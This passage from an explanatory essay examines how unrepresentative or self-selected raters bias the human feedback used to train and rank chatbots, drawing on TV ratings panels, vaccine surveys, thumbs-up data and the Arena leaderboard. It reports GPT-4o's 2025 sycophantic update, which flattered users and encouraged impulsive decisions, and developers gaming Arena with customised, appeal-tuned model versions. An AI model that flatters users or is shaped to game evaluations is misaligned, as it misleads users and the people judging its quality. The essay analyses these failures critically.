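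The meter sample consisted of about 2,300 households that Nielsen had originally chosen for its panel. Between June 2007 and April 2008, the researchers approached the heads of these households by mail, online and in person. They got answers from 95 percent of the former cooperators and 62 percent of the non-cooperators. The diary sample had 9,000 cases, which the researchers also approached by telephone. More than 90 percent of the diary cooperators replied, but the rate among non-cooperators ranged from 20 to 85 percent. The rate was lowest among addresses that Nielsen could not mail, some of which may not have been households.

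| | Meter non-cooperators, compared with cooperators | Diary non-cooperators, compared with cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Smaller, with higher income | Larger and younger, with more children; more often Black; more often renters |
| Equipment | More sets; more often cable, a digital recorder and a big screen | More often digital cable, satellite, a recorder, a big screen, a computer and fast internet |
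| Style of viewing | More unplanned viewing, more visitors | The same, and more viewing in groups |
| Other activities | Less radio | More radio, less time at home |
| Household viewing by time of day | Higher from 8 to 11 pm | Higher from 11 pm to 2 am |
| Individual viewing by time of day | No difference | Lower from 4 to 8 pm, higher from 11 pm to 2 am |
| Broadcast networks | No difference | Lower for CBS and NBC, higher for Univision |
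| Cable networks | Higher for CNN and HBO | Higher for BET, Cartoon Network, HBO and MTV |

Nonresponse bias can differ between estimates from the same panel, so nobody can declare a panel free of it in general. A broadcaster could have trusted the meter panel's estimate of how the big networks divided the audience, even though CNN had grounds to complain about the same panel. Similarly, ratings from a pool of raters might reliably show which reply people find clearer but not which they find too familiar.

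Different kinds of households were also missing from the two tasks. Those that refused a meter were richer and smaller than the rest, while those that did not return a usable diary were larger and more often rented their homes. This may be because a diary takes effort every day, while a meter mostly requires putting up with a device. If so, a developer can't assume that people who turn down an hour of writing rubrics resemble those who turn down an hour of comparing replies.

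Miller and Shagrin give the direction of each difference but not its size, so we cannot tell from the study how far the ratings were off. The researchers also could not learn anything about the 38 percent of meter non-cooperators who refused a second time. With so many comparisons, one or two of the differences may be due to chance. The diary findings have some support from a later project in Dallas, Albuquerque and Paducah, whose launch Research Live (2012) reported. According to Poynter (2013), the people there who did not fill in diaries were again younger, more often renters, and keener on Univision, BET and MTV, and they watched less television overall.

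### Why the response rate is a poor guide

Nonresponse did a lot of damage in 1936, but a sample's response rate is a poor guide to how much nonresponse has biased it. The *Digest* had a response rate of only 15 percent in 1932, when it picked the right winner, and 24 percent in 1936, when it didn't. In 2008, Robert Groves, who led the outside evaluation of the Nielsen study, and Emilia Peytcheva compiled the results of 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias. They found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias, according to a report by the US National Academies.

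Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, reached a similar conclusion from 776 European surveys, all of which used probability samples. Response rates fell by seven or eight percentage points a decade between 1999 and 2020, yet bias did not grow. To measure bias, they looked at respondents from households containing only a married couple. About half of these respondents should be women, since nearly all such couples are a man and a woman. This method detects only bias related to sex, so a survey could do well on it and still miss most of the people who distrust interviewers.

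However, Jabkowski and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers that did find more bias where response rates were lower. A low response rate also always leaves more room for error. In the example above, 14 percent of the invited users responded, and 57 percent of them preferred the detailed reply. If nothing is known about the rest, the share of all invited users who prefer the detailed reply could be anywhere from 8 percent (if every decliner preferred the short reply) to 94 percent (if none did). With a 60 percent response rate and the same result among respondents, the range would be 34 to 74 percent.

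The US Office of Management and Budget requires a nonresponse bias study of any federal survey with a response rate below 80 percent, according to Steinberg et al., in *A Nonresponse Bias Study of the Consumer Expenditure Survey*. The response rate for that survey's interviews fell from 73 percent to 53 percent in the ten years to 2019. Such a rule can't be applied to most rating pools, because they have no response rate.

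### Where raters drop out

A response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number of eligible people the researchers asked. When a platform advertises for raters, it has no list of the people it asked. Even Jabkowski and colleagues left out quota samples, where interviewers look for people until they have enough of each kind, partly because a response rate does not fit them well. Rating work is further complicated because people can leave at five different points.

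| Where people drop out | Who may go missing | What a developer or platform can count |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | People who don't need the money or don't trust the offer | Applicants, but not those who ignored the advertisement |
| Qualification test | People who fail, or give up halfway | The pass rate |
| Choice of task | People who avoid a subject or find the rate too low | Who took each task and, with good records, who saw it |
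| Quitting | People whom the work bores or upsets | Raters who started and then stopped |
| Removal | People who often disagree with the answer key or with other raters | The number removed and the reason |

Most of these losses also occur in some form in surveys, but those from qualification tests and removals result largely from the developer's own decisions. Eckman and colleagues note that language researchers commonly admit only workers who pass an initial quiz or do well on test items hidden among the real ones. Like OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, this removes dissenting raters if the test items are matters of taste.

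Quitting can also change the ratings. Much labelling work exposes people to violence and abuse, and in their short course Eckman and colleagues treat the high turnover as a sign of the toll it takes. If the people most upset by this material leave first, the remaining raters will tend to judge it less harshly. A model trained on their ratings would learn a more lenient standard, even if the pool had perfectly represented the public at the start.

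Small losses at each of the five points can add up. If people who like detailed replies are 15 percent more likely than others to get through each one, they end up about twice as likely to supply ratings (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0), the ratio that produced a 17-point error in the earlier example. The losses could also cancel out, if a test favours one kind of person and dull work drives the same kind away. A developer who knows only the final make-up of the pool can't tell which has happened.

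### How crowdworkers differ from the public

Researchers usually compare the people in the pool with the population as a substitute for a response rate. Most published comparisons cover crowdworkers on platforms that academics use. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were younger and poorer than other Americans and less likely to live in the South. In their course, they also cite a later comparison across countries, which found that crowdworkers tend to be more educated. These findings may not hold for the professionals whom firms such as Mercor now recruit.

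*The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents* (Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer, 2025) compared time diaries from 136 Mechanical Turk workers and 156 Prolific members with 468 diaries from the same period in the government's American Time Use Survey. People on both platforms did less housework and caring for others, travelled less, and spent more time at home and more time alone than the government survey's respondents. Mechanical Turk workers also generally spent longer working, while Prolific members had more leisure. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for demographic traits.

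The samples are small, and some people refused the government survey too. But the Nielsen study found a similar pattern. Households that returned a diary spent more time at home, had fewer visitors and watched less television with other people than households that didn't. People with long stretches at home probably find it easier to fit in either kind of task.

It is unknown whether this affects ratings of chatbots, but it could plausibly matter for some of the qualities that developers still ask people to judge. Someone who spends most of the day alone may enjoy a chatty, affectionate reply more than someone who reads it on the bus to work after picking up the children. A pool that matches the census on age, sex and race could still contain too few people with such busy days.

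### Following up the people who declined

To find out how people who decline to be raters would rate, a developer has to get ratings from some of them. The developer needs a list of the people invited, so the invitations have to go individually to a random sample of a known group, such as the product's users or the members of a probability panel. An open advertisement doesn't work because the developer can't follow up with the people who ignored it.

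The cheapest design collects the ratings before inviting people to join. *Research Cooperators (Polls, Surveys, Panels) are Different from Non-Cooperators*, a trade column in MediaVillage, describes an old test of this kind. Researchers telephoned households to ask what they were watching at that moment, then asked whether they would accept a meter. Only 5 percent refused to answer the viewing question. In five of seven comparisons, the viewing figures for households that agreed to a meter differed from those for the full telephone sample and were closer to those from two existing meter panels. This suggests that the panels' figures were inaccurate partly because of who accepts a meter. A developer could put ten pairs of replies into an ordinary survey, ask at the end whether the respondent would like paid rating work, and compare the choices of those who say yes with everyone else's.

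People who say they would take part don't always do so, so a fuller study would also follow up with those who decline a real invitation. Bilgen et al. point out in a white paper for the survey organisation NORC that most refusals come at the outset, so most of the effort should go to this group. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, the developer might pick 1,000 of the 8,600 decliners at random and offer them a better fee for ten comparisons, contacting them by post or telephone if they ignore email. The new raters should judge the same ten pairs as the existing raters, in the same weeks, as the two groups did in the Nielsen study. Otherwise, a difference between their ratings could come from the items or the date.

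If 62 percent of the decliners responded, as in Nielsen's meter sample, the developer could estimate the gap between raters and decliners on any one pair to within about five percentage points. That is enough to detect the 20-point gap in the example, but not a gap of three or four points. The people who refused both times would still make up about a third of everyone invited. If their preferences differed by ten points from those of the decliners who responded, the estimate for everyone invited would be wrong by about three points.

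Reluctant people may also answer carelessly. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach et al., 2020) reviews earlier research on whether people who are hard to persuade to take part give worse data. If a fifth of the decliners in the example clicked at random, their support for the detailed reply would appear as 40 percent instead of 37, and the gap would look smaller than it is. Including one or two pairs in which one reply is plainly broken would show how common random clicking was.

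The later losses are easier to study because the platform already has some ratings from the people it lost. If every applicant judges the same 50 pairs at the start, in random order, the developer can compare the ratings of those who stayed with the ratings of those who failed the test, quit or were later removed.

If decliners turn out to have different preferences, the first remedy is to change how raters are recruited. Michael Link, then Nielsen's chief methodologist, told Poynter that the real cure for nonresponse bias was finding better ways to recruit households, ahead of any statistical adjustment. Survey organisations appeal to public service as well as offering money, and they send several reminders. Eckman and colleagues also suggest recruiting labellers with more varied motives, but they doubt it will work well because many people have no interest in labelling data. It may be more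 realistic to ask those people to do a short, well-paid task once a year than to join a pool.

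## Using ratings that users volunteer

Chatbot users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and a product with hundreds of millions of users can collect more ratings that way than its developer could afford to buy. The ratings also come from the people who asked the questions, so raters don't have to guess what someone else wanted. But users choose whether to press the button, so the results can be inaccurate even when the large number of ratings makes them look precise.

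### How a million ratings can be worth forty

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the error of any sample average into three factors:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation

The error is the average answer among people who took part minus the average in the whole population, and f is the share of the population that took part. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. The correlation is between each person's answer and whether that person took part, coded as 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't.

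This identity is a version of the covariance formula for nonresponse bias. Meng replaces each person's probability of taking part with a record of whether they did. The covariance then equals the correlation × √(f(1 − f)) × the standard deviation, and dividing it by f gives the identity. The identity holds however people entered the sample, as long as their recorded answers are true.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, half of whom like its new style, and a million of them rate it. The fraction who rate it, f, is 0.001, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly is 0.5. If the correlation between liking the style and rating it is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √999 × 0.5 = 0.079, so the ratings would show about 58 percent approval instead of 50. A random sample of 40 people has the same typical error, 0.5/√40 = 0.079, so the million ratings have an effective sample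 size of 40. The usual margin of error for a million responses is about 0.1 percentage points, and a developer who relied on it would be wrong by 80 times that margin.

The correlation is only 0.005 mainly because so few people take part. In this example, 1,158 of every million users who like the style rate it, compared with 842 of every million who don't. Users who like the style are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to rate it, which seems plausible.

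Collecting more ratings may not help. If ten times as many people take part but enthusiasts remain 1.4 times as likely to do so, the correlation rises from 0.005 to 0.016 and the error is still 8 points. The error would fall to 2.5 points if the correlation stayed at 0.005.

Meng estimated a correlation of about this size for the 2016 US presidential election, using a large survey in which supporters of Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report their choice. At that correlation, reports from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng could work out the correlation only because the election supplied the true result. It can't be calculated from the sample alone, since everyone in the sample took part. Developers who collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings never get a true result to compare them with.

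### Two giant vaccine surveys and a small panel

COVID-19 vaccination gave American survey researchers another rare chance to check their results, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's figures with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

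| Survey | Approximate size | Whom the survey invited | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | A random sample of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | A random sample of households whose phone number or email address the Census Bureau had | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Members of a panel that Ipsos recruits by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

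The small panel's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the two big surveys nearly always missed it. Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April, Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses were as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Even if the CDC's count was off by 5 percent, Delphi-Facebook overestimated by at least 14 points in May.

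Both big surveys started with random samples, so their errors probably came largely from the people they could not reach and the people who ignored the invitation. Ipsos, by contrast, lent tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. Ratings from a thumbs-up button don't even start with a random sample.

In India, too, a survey with about 25,000 responses in a typical week overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 percent on average, while a designed survey of 2,700 overestimated it by 14 percent, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, and 24 of those 29 were too high. Some people may also have claimed a vaccination they had not had, and Meng's identity can't separate this error from selection.

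Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, raised that point in defence of Delphi-Facebook, which their group ran. They also argued that critics had judged the survey on its estimates of the national rate, when it was designed to spot changes and compare places. A bias that raises every state's figure equally does not change the ranking of states. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did on 27 March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

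This is a good defence for rankings, and Bradley and colleagues also found that the survey's ranking of states had become fairly accurate by May. But the survey's overestimate grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading.

A developer who uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to compare two versions of a chatbot only needs to rank them. If the users who leave ratings are simply more cheerful than other users, both versions benefit equally and the comparison is still valid. But if those users are unusually fond of flattery, the more flattering version gains an advantage that collecting more ratings won't remove.

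### Why online reviews pile up at the extremes

Product reviews are the best-studied ratings that people volunteer. In *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009) reported that products on Amazon typically have many five-star ratings, a smaller number of one-star ratings and few in between. They gave two reasons. People mostly buy things they expect to like, and buyers with moderate opinions seldom write reviews. When they had a whole group of students rate a music CD, including those who would never have reviewed it, the scores clustered in the middle.

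In *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that ratings clustered at the extremes on most of them. They found that much of this clustering arose because people with extreme opinions were more likely to post, and that this made the reviews less informative.

The buying effect probably carries over only weakly to chatbots, since people choose the product but not each reply. The silence of the moderately satisfied probably carries over well, because an adequate answer gives nobody much reason to press a button. Here is an invented example of what that could do to a comparison between two versions, each with 10,000 users:

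| User's reaction | Share who press a button | Users of the old version | Users of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted | 5% (thumbs up) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Satisfied | 0.5% (thumbs up) | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Mildly disappointed | 0.5% (thumbs down) | 0 | 2,000 |
| Annoyed | 10% (thumbs down) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The old version gets 90 thumbs up and 100 down, or 47 percent approval. The new one gets 125 up and 110 down, or 53 percent. The developer would conclude that the update went well, even though the share of users who were at least satisfied fell from 90 percent to 70.

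The developer could catch this by comparing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with ratings from a random sample of users. Nielsen does something similar when it combines data from cable set-top boxes with data from its smaller recruited panel.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

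OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how an update to GPT‑4o made it sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not say how much each change contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier that week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

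The thumbs ratings could have misled OpenAI in two ways. First, users who enjoy flattery may rate replies more often than users it irritates, which is the selection error in Meng's identity. Second, most users may enjoy a flattering reply when they read it, even if it leads them to a bad decision a week later. The ratings would then have favoured flattery even if every user had taken part, because a thumb records how a reply feels at the time.

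The second explanation seems more likely. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at their side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, as well as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Patterns of use include people who never rate a response, and OpenAI took the overall results to mean that the testers liked the model. People outside the company can't judge how strong that evidence was without the figures.

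Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy that could support their impression, and it relied on users' positive response instead, a decision it later called wrong. In Coyne's scheme, users had given good evidence about what they liked, and OpenAI had treated it as evidence about what was good for them.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Those users would be volunteers too, and probably keener than most, but they could at least explain in writing what was wrong.

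### Who votes on Arena

The best-known volunteer ratings outside a company's own product come from Arena, a website that ranks AI models. Academics started it in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types in any prompt, reads replies from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and publishes a score for each model. A model that leads a rival by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the votes against it. The ranking now supports a paid evaluation service, which has reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

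Little is known about the voters. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's founders reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users and expected these users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. They did not try to match the voters to any population, so there is no target population for calculating the correlation in Meng's identity. Prolific, by comparison, recruits people by demographic group for its HUMAINE leaderboard.

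Arena could still rank models well if its voters' tastes helped or hurt every model equally, as Reinhart and Tibshirani's argument suggests. That seems unlikely for some tastes. A crowd with many programmers will favour models that write good code and will also ask more programming questions, because Arena's voters write the prompts as well as judge the answers. Separate rankings for different kinds of work help with this, but not if, say, the people who vote on everyday questions are more impressed by technical language than most users are. PRISM's model rankings changed with the raters' region, so who votes can matter a good deal.

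### What an Arena vote measures

A vote shows which of two replies a reader preferred, and many voters can't quickly check whether either is true. Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one case, the winning reply invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The company concluded that voters reward replies that look competent over ones that are correct.

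Surge sells ratings by paid workers, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free ones. The 52 percent figure also seems unlikely to be typical. If people had voted by tossing a coin, Surge would have disagreed with about half of the votes, so the figure would mean that Arena votes contain no information about quality. When Arena's founders had experts judge a sample of comparisons in 2024, the experts agreed with the voters 72 to 83 percent of the time, although some of those comparisons paired a strong model with a much weaker one. The example from *The Wizard of Oz* still illustrates the problem fairly, and a random sample of the public could easily have made the same mistake.

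Arena can avoid this weakness where a machine can check the work. Its newer Agent Arena ranks models that carry out tasks on a computer, and one of its scores measures how reliably they run commands. Since October 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, an AI judge has decided which commands failed because of the model's own mistake. No similar check exists for whether an explanation was clear or a joke was funny.

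### How developers can raise their scores

A developer who knows what voters like can build a model to suit them. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the public release. Surge reports that this version produced bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer when asked the time. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public version to the site.

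A developer can also enter many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million Arena contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model to see how much scores vary by chance. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

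Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by picking the highest of many scores. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, roughly that of the Cohere copies, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

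The size of this advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues gave inconsistent figures from their simulations, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that such figures depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions varied. It estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, enough to win 51 to 52 percent of votes against an equally strong model, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

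Both sides have a point. Some of the gain from choosing the best of many versions comes from luck, and it vanishes once new people vote on the released model. The rest remains because Arena's voters do like that version best. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but this is true only if Arena's voters want what other users want. Willison objected that Arena's initial response ignored this incentive to game the ranking, and that hiding the other versions' scores deprives the public of useful information about how well each company is doing.

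Developers can also learn from the prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received 30 percent combined. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment did not show that the model would gain as much with human voters. Arena also said it shows the strongest models more often to give visitors a better experience, which happens to favour the biggest companies.

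Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Under its rules of April 2026, a developer who wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one the public will get. Arena removes the model if the two differ, or if the public can't use it within two weeks of the score's publication. These rules address what Meta did in 2025.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows private testing. A developer may test several versions under anonymous labels, usually until each has at least 1,000 votes, and Arena shares the results privately. If the developer then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until there are enough new votes to correct for a lucky result in testing. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on the number of versions, perhaps three at a time, and for permanent publication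 of every score. The policy requires neither, so leaderboard readers can't tell whether a model was the only version its developer tested or the best of 27.

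## Managing raters who do the work for a living

Paid raters, unlike volunteers, have a financial reason to keep coming back. Survey researchers call someone who answers often, mainly for the income, a professional respondent, and they have three worries about such people. When a few people supply most of the data, their personal habits can be mistaken for the views of the whole pool. Practice may change how people answer. And people who come for the money may hurry, or may hold different opinions from people who come for other reasons. It helps to consider these worries separately, because a developer who dismisses everyone who rates a lot will stop a few people from dominating the data but may lose the most careful raters.

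### Frequent respondents and the quality of their answers

Heavy survey-taking is common in opt-in panels. Hillygus, Jackson and Young (2014), in *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels*, cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 1 percent of the members of the ten largest American market-research panels completed 34 percent of the questionnaires. Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues (2024), in *Survey Professionalism*, measured survey-taking from people's web-browsing histories rather than asking them. About a third of the people recruited through Lucid, a marketplace that combines respondents from many suppliers, made more than 100 visits to survey sites on a typical day online. The figure was about 8 percent for YouGov and 2 percent for people who answered a Facebook advertisement. People who sell their browsing data may be unusually motivated by money, and adjusting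 for that could lower the Lucid figure to as little as a fifth.

The evidence that frequent survey takers give worse answers is weak. Hillygus and her co-authors examined 1,000 American adults who took a long political survey around the 2010 congressional election. Those who took many surveys were less likely to drop out before the second round and no more likely to give the same answer all the way down a list. They skipped more questions, said "don't know" more often and typed more junk into text boxes. But most of these differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for political knowledge, so the frequent survey takers may have known less about politics rather than made less effort.

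Matthijsse, De Leeuw and Hox (2015), in *Internet panels, professional respondents, and data quality*, reached a similar conclusion from 19 Dutch panels that together covered 90 percent of the country's online market-research respondents. They identified a professional type of respondent, opposite to an altruistic type, but did not find professionals to be a great threat to data quality. *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels* even found, in four surveys of about 2,400 people each, that novices gave the most low-quality answers, although professionals were the most likely to have joined for money.

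That last result does not show that experience makes people careful, because careless novices may quit out of boredom or be thrown out before they have taken enough surveys to count as professionals. A developer who compares new raters with experienced ones has the same problem, and can solve it only by following the same people over time.

Frequent respondents can also make a sample more representative. In the 2010 survey, 89 percent of people who belonged to one panel said they had voted, compared with 74 percent of those in three or more. Turnout was 45.5 percent in a large government survey, so removing the frequent respondents would have raised an estimate that was already far too high. Hillygus and colleagues suspect that the occasional respondents took part because they liked politics, while the frequent ones did it for the money and would have been just as willing to answer questions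 on other topics.

If the same holds for AI, a pool without people who rate for income would lean towards people fascinated by chatbots, like the hobbyists Arena's founders expected among their voters. Someone who rates replies to pay the rent may be closer to the ordinary user. The evidence comes from one political survey, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to treat payment as a defect.

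Raters who depend on the income have good reason to choose the reply the client seems to want, because a rating platform can drop people who often disagree with its answer key or with other raters. Opinion surveys mostly avoid this risk, since a pollster can't tell whether a respondent's opinion is the "right" one.

### What practice changes

Panel conditioning is a change in people's behaviour or answers caused by taking part in a panel. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) describes an experiment on the Pew Research Center's panel. After a survey about news in November 2019, Pew left 1,000 randomly chosen members out of further surveys on the subject and invited the other 10,855 to six more. In August 2020, 57 percent of the members left out said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50 percent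 of those invited.

Amaya and her co-authors think the lower figure is probably more accurate, because people overstate worthy habits to strangers and admit the truth once they trust the researcher. But Pew had no record of what its panelists actually read, and tired respondents might produce the same drop. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (2024), which used an Australian panel, found little support for the idea that repeated questioning improves answers about attitudes. It suggests that people who feel attached to a panel may become more inclined to give socially desirable answers.

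Other effects seem modest. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023, *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*) found that highly experienced members of a German panel rushed through the questionnaire 6 percentage points more often than less experienced ones. They were no more likely to say "don't know" or to pick the first option or the middle of the scale.

These results may be too reassuring for rating work. The Pew panel's surveys cover topics as varied as religion, technology and elections, and Amaya and colleagues say that earlier research found little cause for concern in panels that vary their topics. A full-time rater might compare chatbot replies all week, which is far more repetition of a single task than any of these studies tested.

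Repeated interviewing can affect answers to even a plain factual question. The US government's Current Population Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, interviews a household for four months, leaves it alone for eight, and interviews it for four more. Households start at different times, so researchers can compare eight groups at different stages in any month. Apart from chance, the groups should all show the same unemployment rate. They don't, although people dropping out may explain part of the gap.

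Audience researchers limit how long a household can serve. Nielsen has traditionally replaced the households in its American meter panel after about two years, partly because people tire of pressing the meter's button. It asked diary households to take part for only a week. Pew doesn't limit how long its panel members serve. Members who had stayed since 2014 had taken an average of 58 surveys by October 2020, but Pew has recruited new members about once a year, so it always has newcomers to compare with them.

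### How few people a large platform supplies

A platform's advertised size reveals little about how many people will do a particular buyer's work. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, estimated the real number with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch:

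population ≈ (number in first catch × number in second catch) / number in both

In 2015 two researchers ran large surveys on Mechanical Turk at the same time. One drew 9,950 workers, the other 3,014, and 1,839 took both. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839, or about 16,300 workers in the pool.

Those were unusually large surveys. For their main estimate, Stewart and his co-authors used a version that allows for people joining and leaving, with records of 33,408 workers from seven laboratories. Amazon advertised 500,000 registered workers, but the average laboratory could reach only about 7,300 in any three months. Half of those left within about seven months, and new people replaced them. More than a third of the workers had taken part in studies at more than one laboratory, so a developer who hires through two vendors for variety may be paying some of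 the same people twice.

Better pay did not widen the pool of workers. The worst-paid quarter of tasks drew on about 8,400 workers and the best-paid quarter on about 6,200. Batch size mattered much more. The smallest batches could reach about 3,400 workers and the largest about 11,400. This is probably because the most active workers watch for new tasks and take them before others see them, especially if the tasks pay well. The laboratories did not vary pay or batch size at random, so other differences between the tasks may have contributed. Still, a developer who raises pay and posts work in small batches should expect to get these same active workers.

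### Anthropic's pool in 2022

Anthropic's early rating pool came to depend on a small group of regular crowdworkers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues invited American workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification to talk to a model and choose between two replies at each turn. About 20 people produced roughly 80 percent of the data. The researchers reviewed these people's conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied.

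The resulting group of about 30 "select" workers got the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's weekly comparisons, so about 15 people did most of its rating. The Mechanical Turk workers opted in to more work, and Anthropic paid them by the task, which rewarded quick conversations, while it could pay Upwork freelancers by the hour. A looser group of other Mechanical Turk workers mainly tried to provoke harmful replies. None of this describes Anthropic's present pool.

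Anthropic hoped that the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. That works best when many people judge independently, but a few people did most of the judging here. The researchers also talked to the select workers every day on Slack to give guidance and discuss difficult cases. The channel was useful for reporting bugs and pay problems, but it could also lead the workers to converge on a shared view of what made a good reply.

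Bai and colleagues saw signs that practice might be changing the ratings. In one test, the scores of a set of older-style models were closer together than in an earlier experiment. The main difference between the two experiments was how the models generated their replies, but the researchers thought the workers' expectations might also have shifted as they got used to better models. They also suspected that long-serving workers, whom they had discouraged from repeating themselves, might have moved on to more esoteric conversations. If so, the model was being trained on questions that few customers would ask.

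### Models that learn the rater

A reward model can predict its raters' choices better by learning their habits. If one prolific rater likes bullet points and mostly asks about cooking, the model can learn that responses with bullet points are preferred in conversations about cooking. It will then predict that rater's choices very well and other people's less well.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested for this in 2019, in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three language-understanding datasets written by crowdworkers. Models did better when the input identified who had written each example, and could recognise the most productive writers from the text alone. The models often did worse on examples by people who had written none of the training data. Ordinary test scores had not revealed this drop, because the same people had written the training and test examples.

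Those workers wrote whole examples, so their individual habits could affect the data more than if they had only chosen between two replies. The effect is probably smaller in most preference data. But Anthropic's workers wrote the user's side of the conversation as well as choosing the replies, and each choice affected what came next.

The usual checks won't detect the problem if the same raters appear in both parts of the divided data. Bai and his co-authors used a standard split, with 95 percent of the data for training and 5 percent for testing. They also divided the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and checked whether a chatbot trained to score well on one model also scored well on the other. The two models' scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples. This is a good way to catch a chatbot that exploits accidents in one half of the data. But if the same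 few people supplied most of both halves, both reward models would learn those people's tastes, and comparing the models' scores wouldn't reveal them.

### What 30,000 comparisons are worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for data that come in clusters, such as interviews with several people in one village. Here the cluster is a rater who supplies m comparisons:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

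The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between raters. The effective sample size is the number of comparisons divided by the design effect.

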